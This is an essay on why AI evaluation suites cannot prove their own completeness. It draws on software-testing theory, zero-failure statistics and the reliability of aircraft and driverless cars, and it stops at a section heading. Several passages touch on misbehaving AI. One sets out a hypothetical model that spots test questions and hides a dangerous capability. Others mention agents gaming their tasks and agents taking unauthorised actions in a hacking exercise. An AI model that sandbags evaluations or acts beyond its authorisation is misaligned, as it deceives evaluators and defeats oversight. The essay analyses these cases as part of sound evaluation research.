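# Why AI evaluations cannot establish their own completeness, and why there are so many of them

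## What an evaluation is and what complete coverage would mean

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a model chosen inputs, records what the model writes or does, and grades the result. AI companies run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Government institutes and a growing number of independent groups run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, with what safeguards, and to whom.

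A test gives direct evidence only about the inputs it includes. It is evidence about an untested input only if that input resembles the tested ones in the respects that matter, and the tester has to assume that resemblance or justify it some other way. Testers usually run many evaluations together as an evaluation suite, and the same limit applies to the suite. Even a large, carefully made suite can miss something important without any sign of the omission in its scores.

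### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the basic terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers run each task several times, and each attempt is a trial. A grader scores each trial. The grader may be code, a second model working from a written scoring guide, or a person. Some graders read the transcript, the full record of the trial, while others check the outcome, the state of things afterwards. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

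Testers seldom test a model by itself. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a database, inside software (a "harness") that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. The grader also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a published evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring). The grader had rejected the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

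The last part is a threshold, the rule that turns a score into a decision. It may be a pass mark for a small product, or a description of what the model can do for a major model release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, puts Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because of this rating.

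An invented case will make the later arguments easier to follow. A firm wants an assistant to answer its customers' email. The assistant consists of a language model, a page of instructions and access to the order database. The firm's staff write down ten types of failure that worry them:

- wrong refund amounts
- promises that company policy forbids
- disclosure of another customer's data
- false statements about products
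- out-of-date prices
- cancelling the wrong order
- rudeness
- legal or medical advice
- obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message
- failing to pass a serious complaint to a human

They write 100 test conversations for each type, 1,000 in all. A second model grades each conversation against the list, and the threshold for launch is that every conversation passes. After the launch, the assistant will handle one million conversations a day, so about every minute and a half it will handle as many as the whole suite contains.

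### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capability and others measure propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it tried. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user or taking risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It produces the best allocation when gender and age play no part, so a test of its skill alone could miss its failures, which come from this tendency.

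The two call for different mathematics. A common model of capability, from the theory of human testing, puts the probability of success on a task at σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ a curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

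P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The probability is high only when the tendency θ lies between b₁ and b₂, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. One example is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average winnings are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best, but a reckless system would choose the third and a timid one the first. In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

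The aim also changes how a tester counts trials. Suppose an assistant calculates a certain refund correctly in 75% of attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts is about 98%, which is good evidence that it can do the calculation. The chance that all three are correct is 42%, and a firm whose customers each write in once will care about that consistency. Testers of capability therefore work on elicitation, trying better prompts, tools or further training to bring out what the model can do. Testers of propensity want to know what the model does without that help. In practice the two kinds of testing overlap. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on simulated networks in 2026, some of the agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

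Propensity results depend heavily on which situations the tester picks. If the email assistant makes forbidden promises only to angry customers, its rate of forbidden promises will rise with the share of angry customers in the test. For this reason, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize the usual practice of reporting one overall rate for a bias or tendency.

### Behaviour space and the two distributions

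A model's behaviour space is everything it could do across all the situations in which people might use it. This space is very large even for a modest product. Suppose that customer conversations differ in only ten respects, such as language, mood, product and thread length, and that each has five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, kinds of conversation, and 1,000 tests can cover only about one in ten thousand of them. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, likewise notes that when AI systems interact with one another, the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with each added pattern of interaction.

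Most of those ten million kinds probably don't need a test of their own. An assistant that can handle French and late parcels will usually handle a French email about a late parcel. But that is a claim about how the model generalises, and the firm needs some basis for it.

Two distributions describe which parts of the space matter for a given purpose. The test distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in the tests, and the deployment distribution is how often it occurs in actual use. A hidden instruction from an outsider appears in one in ten conversations in the firm's suite, but perhaps one in 50,000 in its real mail. Testers often create such a gap on purpose, because a suite full of easy cases would teach them little. OpenAI built one set of Astra's safety tests around real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not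 represent average traffic.

A score therefore has to come with a statement of what it is a score on. NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which an analyst must estimate from those questions using a statistical model. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) goes further and treats the deployment distribution as part of the claim itself. In its example, engineers evaluate a driverless car for particular roads, weather and traffic, and they need evidence from snow to make claims about snow. For chat products, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises that when a test is meant to show how useful a customer-facing application is, its prompts, style of interaction and difficulty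 should approximate real use.

Matching the frequencies of real use isn't enough, because a rare failure may do severe harm. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes that testers divide the possible scenarios into regions and estimate how often each region arises in practice and how severe a failure there would be. For the email assistant, a clumsy tone would score high on frequency and a leak of bank details high on severity.

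### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is how much of the behaviour space a suite tests. Nobody can measure the whole space, so people count at least three different things in its place.

*Category coverage* is the share of the items on a list, such as risks, product features or tools, that the suite tests. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, includes a measure of this sort called tool coverage. If an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three of them, tool coverage is 0.30. The paper acknowledges that one trivial call counts for as much as a hundred varied ones, so it adds four further measures of coverage.

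*Usage coverage* is the share of actual use that involves the kinds of situation the suite includes. *Failure coverage* is the share of the system's failure types that the suite exposes. A failure type is a set of unwanted behaviours that graders count as one kind, so failure coverage depends partly on how finely graders sort those behaviours.

Suppose the firm's assistant has eight types of failure, though the staff don't know this. Only three are on the list of ten. One of the other five is answering the latest message in a long thread and ignoring the questions in earlier ones. Every test conversation is a single short email in English, and such emails make up 55% of the firm's mail. The suite exposes two of the eight types. It misses one listed type, disclosing data, because that happens only when a customer forwards a long thread. It would miss the five unlisted types even if they occurred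 in a test, because the grader checks only for the ten on the list.

With the same effort, the firm could have drawn 1,000 conversations at random from last month's mail and had staff read every reply for anything wrong. The table compares the two suites, again with invented figures.

| | Suite written from the list | Random sample of real mail |
|---|---|---|
| Category coverage | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
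| Usage coverage | 55% | 98% |
| Failure coverage | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The random sample looks better on two rows, but it contains no hidden instructions, and an attacker needs only one message. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would affect about ten customers a day and would most likely be missing from the sample. I would not rank the two suites from these figures without knowing how bad each failure is.

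Experiments also show that the overall pass rate can miss a defect even when category coverage is high, and that a suite can detect a defect when coverage is zero. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) studies suites that a generator fills in from an agent's specification by combining requirements, types of user and kinds of scenario. If a defect affects b scenarios that used to pass, in a suite of N, it can lower the overall pass rate by at most b/N, so a defect that breaks 40 conversations in a suite of 1,000 can lower it by at most four percentage points. The study's detection threshold was ten points, and for four of the five defects that its method could trace to particular scenarios, the largest possible drop was no more than that. In a retail setting, the suite detected a defect that made the agent escalate cases, although no scenario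 covered it by the tracing measure.

Each kind of coverage also requires different knowledge. The firm can calculate category coverage from its own list and estimate usage coverage from its mail. To calculate failure coverage, it would have to know how many failure types exist, which is what it hoped to learn from the tests. No convention settles which figure to report or how high it should be. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are adequate, and describes practitioners relying on project-specific judgements instead.

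### The question

A suite is complete if it has full failure coverage for the failures that somebody has reason to care about. Suppose the firm repairs the two faults it found and reruns its suite, and all 1,000 conversations pass. Can those results show that the suite is complete?

People outside the testing teams already act as though evaluation results apply well beyond the tests. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with independent evaluators or auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published that month, quoted people in the field on how much such work can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, called it "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the specific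 test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the difficulty grows as testers move from a model to a system and then to several agents at once, because each step adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, said it was hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations were sufficient.

The evaluators all saw some value in the work. Stosz counted evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen said there was now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game their tasks, they do so without any long-term goal beyond the task. Testing helped produce this substantive finding. But the evaluators doubted the inference from tested settings to untested ones, which the firm also makes when it treats a clean result as permission to launch.

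Evaluators often have to limit their testing to the time they are given. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but received four, according to a SecureBio disclosure reported by NPR. It narrowed the scope of its assessment to fit the time available. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

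## Why test results cannot show that the tests were enough

The firm's 1,000 passes cannot show that its suite is complete. The argument runs as follows:

1. A suite observes a finite number of interactions.
2. Two possible models can agree on every one of those interactions and differ somewhere else.
3. Coverage is a relation between the suite and the whole behaviour space, and the results describe only the suite's side of it.
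4. A claim that the suite is complete therefore needs a premise about the untested part of the space, and the results do not supply one.

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one hypothesis, so the evidence alone cannot decide between them.

### Two assistants with the same results

Two versions of the repaired assistant could differ only in how they handle long email threads. Version A reads a customer's whole thread and answers every question in it. Version B does the same for threads of up to five messages, but its software cuts longer threads down to the latest message, so it ignores the earlier questions. The versions have no other faults. Every test conversation is a single short email, so both versions give the same replies and score 1,000 out of 1,000.

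The suite is complete for version A, which has no failure left for it to miss, but incomplete for version B. The scores are the same either way, so the firm cannot calculate from them which version it has. Running each test a hundred times wouldn't help, because both versions would still get the same scores. An engineer could settle the matter by reading the code that prepares the threads, but the evidence for version A would then come from the code, not the scores.

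Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies a formal version of this argument to alignment, which roughly means acting on the goals and rules that the developers intended. Let a hypothesis θ fix how a model behaves in every possible interaction, and let P_θ(D) be the probability of seeing the test data D if θ is true. If θ and θ′ give the same behaviour in every interaction that the evaluation can reach, then P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D. Any rule that uses only D is then equally likely to accept the model whether θ or θ′ is true. A larger test suite rules out some hypotheses, but others remain possible as long as the suite cannot reach every interaction.

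The theorem assumes that such pairs exist among the hypotheses worth considering, which is a mild assumption for a system as flexible as a language model. A critic could still challenge this assumption, for example by showing that the training process could never produce the second member of the pair. But the critic would then be using support from outside the tests to make a claim about untested behaviour, as step 4 requires.

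The two models can behave the same in tests and differently in use without any deceit. In an illustration from Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in actual use do. Three different agents look safe in the tests. One avoids lava everywhere, another steers by the guardrails and fails without them, and the third takes a risky shortcut wherever guardrails are sparse.

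### The argument in software testing

Programmers knew about this problem long before anyone tested a language model. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, a wiki page of his quotations, traces the remark to a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, explained the reasoning using a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they did not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Similarly, the email firm cares only about the conversations that will take place, but it doesn't know which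 those will be.

Dijkstra argued that testers who treat the circuit as a black box can only try a sample of cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. He doubted that programs for generating more test cases would help, and proposed studying the circuit's internal structure instead. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes someone who examines a mechanism and becomes convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". A few tests can then support a general conclusion, because a premise about the structure links the tested cases to the untested ones.

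Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors, which sounds like the opposite of this section's claim. The theorem depends on two properties of the rule a tester uses to choose tests, such as "run every line of the program at least once". The rule is *reliable* if the test sets that follow it either all pass or all fail. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one set that follows the rule exposes an error. *Consistent and complete*, a University of Washington teaching slide, calls the same two properties "consistent" and "complete".

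To prove this, suppose the rule is reliable and valid, and one test set following it passes. If the program contained an error, some set following the rule would fail, because the rule is valid. Every such set would then fail, because the rule is reliable. But one passed, so the program contains no error.

The hard part is showing that a rule is both reliable and valid. A correct program passes every test, so any rule is reliable and valid for it. So once a program has passed a test set, the rule is reliable and valid if and only if the program is correct, and proving that the rule has both properties amounts to proving that the program is correct.

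Version B of the assistant shows how each property can fail. The rule "write 100 conversations for each type of failure" is not reliable, because another team following it might have included a long thread and seen Version B fail, even though Version B passed the firm's own set. The rule "write 100 single short emails for each type" is not valid, because no set written under it would ever contain a long thread.

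Goodenough and Gerhart also gave examples in which running every statement or every path of a program was not enough. Such examples are easy to construct. Suppose a one-line program should return the price minus the postage, but the programmer forgot to subtract the postage. A test order with free postage runs the whole program and passes.

Later theorists made the missing premise an explicit assumption. In *Determining Correctness by Testing*, Brooks (1980) studied programs that are either correct or differ from the correct program only by errors of a specified class. Under that restriction, testing can show that a program is correct. If the firm somehow knew that its assistant's only possible fault was a wrong percentage in one of four refund bands, four emails, one for each band, would show whether the assistant was correct, leaving aside variation between runs.

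Bernot (1991) generalised the point, arguing that nobody can judge a set of tests without a set of hypotheses about the program and an oracle. The hypotheses express the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and the oracle is a means of deciding whether the program behaved correctly on each test. In an AI evaluation, the grader is the oracle. Bernot (1992) pointed out in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* that the number of tests needed depends on the strength of the hypotheses. For example, a firm needs to test only one short refund email if it assumes its assistant treats them all alike, but has to test every one if it assumes nothing.

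### The same results under different assumptions

In AI evaluation these hypotheses often go unstated, and people who hold different ones can draw opposite conclusions from the same transcript. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and testers ask it 200 questions.

If the model answers nearly all of the 200 questions correctly, the testers conclude that it has the dangerous knowledge. But a look-up table containing only those questions and their answers would produce the same transcript, and it would be useless on any other question.

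Suppose the model gets nearly all the test questions wrong, and the testers conclude that it lacks the knowledge. A model with full knowledge would produce the same transcript if it recognised the test questions and passed them to a component that answered badly. It would still give real help on any other question.

Both cases are deliberately unrealistic, and most readers will reject them at once. They may dismiss the look-up table because they know that the testers wrote the questions after the model's training had ended, which an outsider could check. They may dismiss the concealing model because they believe that training gives a model no reason to hide what it can do, but this is a theory about training that researchers disagree on.

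Another 200 questions of the same sort would not resolve that disagreement, because a tester who thinks the model may be concealing an ability and a tester who thinks it lacks the ability both expect more wrong answers. They need evidence about whether the model is concealing the ability, such as the results of trying to bring it out with further training.

### Objections

When a system has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly makes this point against Dijkstra's slogan, and rightly adds that tests also prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. Suppose the firm's refund calculator takes one of five product classes, a number of days from 1 to 30, and one of three payment methods. The firm can test all 450 combinations.

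The proof assumes that the calculator's answer depends only on those three inputs, as described. If the calculator also uses the date, and a tax rule changes in January, 450 passing tests in October don't cover January. The same problem applies to Dijkstra's multiplier. If a flaw made each result depend on the previous multiplication as well, the number of cases to test would rise from 2⁵⁴ to 2¹⁰⁸.

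A language model also has a finite number of possible inputs, because it reads a limited amount of text built from a fixed vocabulary. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs just 20 pieces long. The firm could more sensibly test one conversation of each of the nearly ten million kinds in the assistant's behaviour space. This would take about ten days at the assistant's normal workload. It would cover every kind but leave nearly all individual conversations untested, so the firm would still have to assume that the assistant treats all conversations of one kind alike.

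Random sampling avoids some of these difficulties. A firm that draws its test conversations at random from real mail can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that future mail resembles past mail, the grader catches the failures and the model stays the same. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that the last condition often fails, because developers keep updating their models after testing them. Even when all the conditions hold, the limit does not identify which kinds of failure remain.

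Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in the two settings. Let I be the amount of information that the model's input carries about which setting it is in, measured in natural units. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, then

V ≤ √(2I)

When the input carries no such information, I is zero and the model must behave the same way on average in both settings. But if I is only 0.02, about 3% of its maximum, the bound still allows a failure rate 20 percentage points higher in use than in the tests. To estimate I, the firm would have to compare its test emails with its real ones, because the pass rate does not measure it.

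*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses oversight in large task spaces and finds that finite samples systematically under-cover rare states with high losses. Nayebi concludes that overseers should target the parts of the space that are critical for safety instead of covering it uniformly. To do that, they have to know which parts those are, and they can't learn this from a sample that contains none of the rare states.

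Suppose the firm hires outsiders to write a second suite of 500 conversations to check the first. If one of these exposes a new type of failure, the firm learns that its original suite was incomplete. If none does, the firm has 1,500 conversations that all pass, but it still does not know whether they are enough. It would face the same problem after adding a third suite.

The outsiders may still be worth hiring. They may know something about the customers that the staff do not, for example that business customers forward very long threads, and then their tests will find failures that another 500 emails from the staff would have missed. CeSIA calls the remaining difficulty "unknown unknowns", because people can only test for what they anticipate, and a model may have whole categories of risk that nobody has thought of.

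The objection I find most serious is that all of science generalises from samples, so AI evaluators shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. The blog post *dijkstra was only partially correct about testing* (2019) compares a tester with a physicist who drops an apple to learn about falling objects in general and doesn't need to drop all of them.

A physicist doesn't have to test every apple, because the physicist has a theory of why things fall, in which mass and distance matter but an apple's colour and owner do not. Evaluators have only fragments of a comparable theory. They have good reason to expect a model to combine familiar features, as in a question in French about a late parcel, but they know much less about which unusual combinations will cause trouble and which apparently irrelevant details matter. Research from 2023 that CeSIA cites found that performance could vary by up to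 76% with seemingly trivial changes to the format of the worked examples in a prompt. Newer models may well vary less, but an evaluator who tested one format would still have needed some reason to think the others were safe to skip.

We don't always need a full theory of how something works to rely on it. People took aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists explained how it relieved pain, and they reasonably expected the next tablet to work because they had a great deal of experience with similar patients and similar doses. That experience would have been a poor guide to an untried combination of drugs. Long experience with a language model can likewise justify confidence in it for the kinds of use people have already seen.

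### Whether looking inside the model would settle it

If black-box results need an outside premise, the model's internals are an obvious place to look for one. Agarwal (2026) claims in *No Certificate for Alignment* that formal certification of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs is impossible under standard assumptions. The preprint bases this claim on two theorems, one about evidence and one about computation. Only the second adds a premise to the argument above.

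The theorem about evidence concerns a checker that must finish in a reasonable time and so can put only finitely many queries to a model. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems that agree on all of them, although one is aligned and the other is not. This is step 2 again, taken as an assumption. It follows that a checker which never approves a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones. (Agarwal calls a checker "complete" when it rejects no aligned system, which is a different property from the completeness of a suite.)

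The proof also assumes that the checker sees only the answers to its queries. This assumption matters in Agarwal's own example, where a model receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for both. But anyone who can read θ can tell the models apart without testing them, and a tester who knows that the model has a single threshold can do so by trying x = 0.05.

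Agarwal shows that in this example, n tests leave a stretch of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 1/20 with nine tests, in which the checker wrongly rejects aligned models. But the derivation places the boundary between aligned and misaligned models in the widest gap after the tester has chosen the tests. A tester who knew the boundary beforehand would put a test at the boundary. In this small case, knowing the system's structure and the standard it has to meet helps far more than running many tests.

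The theorem about computation applies even to a checker with full access to the model's parameters. For a common class of neural networks, deciding whether a property holds for every input is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no method gives the right answer in all cases. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

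These results concern the worst case across a whole class of models. They don't rule out verifying a particular model, or any model over a limited range of inputs. Agarwal verified a network with only 32 hidden units over a limited range, using a method that calculates guaranteed bounds on the output for a region of inputs. The method certified a region covering 49% of the intended safe area. That region contains infinitely many inputs, and no finite set of black-box tests alone could have given the same guarantee. The method was inconclusive for larger regions, possibly because its bounds were too loose or because the network failed somewhere in them.

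Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the email assistant. Researchers can examine a language model's internal representations, but Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to tell whether a feature reflects robust alignment or a shortcut that happens to work in the tests.

### What does not follow

Evaluations are still useful. If the assistant leaks one customer's bank details in a test, and the grader is right about it, then the claim that it never leaks them is false, however large the suite is. The firm's 1,000 clean conversations also rule out every version of the assistant that reliably fails on any of them, including the one the firm had before the repairs. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, held that testing is meant to uncover errors, not to certify correctness, and that a standard of adequacy should assess how well somebody has done the testing.

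Some test suites are more complete than others. If the firm adds 100 long threads to its suite, the new suite will separate version A from version B and still catch everything the old one caught. *A Mathematical Framework for the Investigation of Testing* (1983) compares the power of testing methods by how closely they approximate a full verification, and interprets the idea that successful tests raise confidence in a program. Such comparisons don't require either suite to be complete, but they are harder when each suite catches failures the other misses.

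A developer can also report passing results without claiming more than they support. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which guarantee they are giving up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it does not cover. The email firm could write that its assistant showed none of the ten listed failures in 1,000 single short emails in English, and that the firm has not tested threads, other languages or unlisted failures.

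## What a run of tests without failures proves

The email firm would probably like its report to include a figure for how often the assistant goes wrong in use, which it can estimate by sampling. Suppose its staff draw 1,000 new conversations at random from recent mail, run the repaired assistant once on each, read every reply and find nothing wrong. The true failure rate may be zero, or just low enough that no failures appeared in 1,000 conversations. The firm can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

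### The 3/n bound

Let p be the chance that the assistant fails on a conversation drawn at random. It gets one conversation right with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 would happen about once in 23,000 tries, so the firm can dismiss that rate. If p were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 37% of the time, so the firm can't dismiss it. By convention, statisticians rule out the rates that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the solution of

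(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At one million conversations a day, a rate that high would mean about 3,000 failures a day. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the firm needs about three million clean tests.

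| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Time to read the replies, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 50,000 hours |

The 5% means that an assistant that fails on 0.3% or more of conversations would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 0.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test.

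One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A firm that finds one failure and repairs it can't drop that conversation from the count and claim 3/n for the rest, because the repaired assistant is a new version and needs a new run without failures.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the draws are independent. Suppose the staff had taken 100 conversations and reworded each ten times. If the ten versions of a conversation always pass or fail together, the 1,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3%. The firm's original suite is an even worse basis for the calculation, because the staff wrote its conversations from a list and then repaired the assistant until it passed them all.

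The test conversations must also come from the same distribution as the conversations in actual use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) set the same condition for ordinary software and noted that the reliability of one operating system differs greatly from site to site.

Finally, the grader has to recognise a failure when it occurs. If the grader misses half of all failures, the chance of seeing one on any test is only p/2. A clean run then shows that p/2 is at most 3/n, so p can be as high as 6/n. The bound for 1,000 tests doubles to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day. In general, if the grader misses a share m of failures,

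p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − m))

A clean run gives the firm no estimate of m, because it looks the same whether there were no failures or the grader missed them all. The staff could add replies with known faults to the pile and count how many the grader catches. That would measure m for faults like the ones they planted. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, m is 1 for that kind, and a clean run puts no upper bound on how often it happens.

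Even when every assumption holds, the 0.3% is a limit on all kinds of failure together, from clumsy sentences to leaked bank details.

### Aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power stations faced this arithmetic decades ago, at much lower failure rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil airliners were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

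In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a very strict reliability requirement by running the software. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli observed that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

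They also considered a method that looks more efficient, in which testers remove each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to uncover the frequent faults early, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

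Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They thought this was little help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

A language model that answers email is closer to the exception. At the assistant's normal workload, the firm could generate three million test replies in three days. Reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person, so the firm would have to use an automatic grader. False alarms would be manageable. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand, the staff would have 3,000 replies to check, which would take about 50 hours. Missed failures would be a bigger problem, because nobody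 would read the replies that the grader passed.

Conventional software went through a similar change. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much engineers know about systems of that type.

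### What to expect after a clean run

The 3/n bound says which failure rates are hard to reconcile with the results. A manager may want something more direct, namely the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failures, is

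t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

The same formula applies to the email firm, with conversations in place of hours. After 1,000 clean conversations, the chance of getting through the next day's million without a failure is about 0.1%. After three million clean conversations, it is 75%.

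People usually know something about a new system before they test it. The firm may know that the previous version ran for a year with few complaints, and it would be odd to ignore this. Littlewood and Strigini agree that prior beliefs matter, but their calculation shows how strong those beliefs must be. A thousand hours of testing without a failure adds very little, so an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after such a test must more or less believe in the million hours before it begins.

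They then considered whether a development team's record could justify such a strong belief. If all eight systems a team has built met their target, and we start with no opinion of the team, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too. That leaves a 10% chance of missing the target, which is high for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the ninth system is similar to the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

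### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

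That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Suppose instead that the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers, and the developer wants to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed, and this one would require about 96. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

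Claims about common events take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer could use about four million injury-free miles to show that its cars were involved in injuries no more often than human drivers. Test driving could therefore settle some safety questions before release, but not the one about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

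Cars that already carry paying passengers build up miles far faster than a test fleet of 100. But those miles come after the decision to release the cars, and they are evidence about the software in use at the time, which the developer may have since replaced.

### Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

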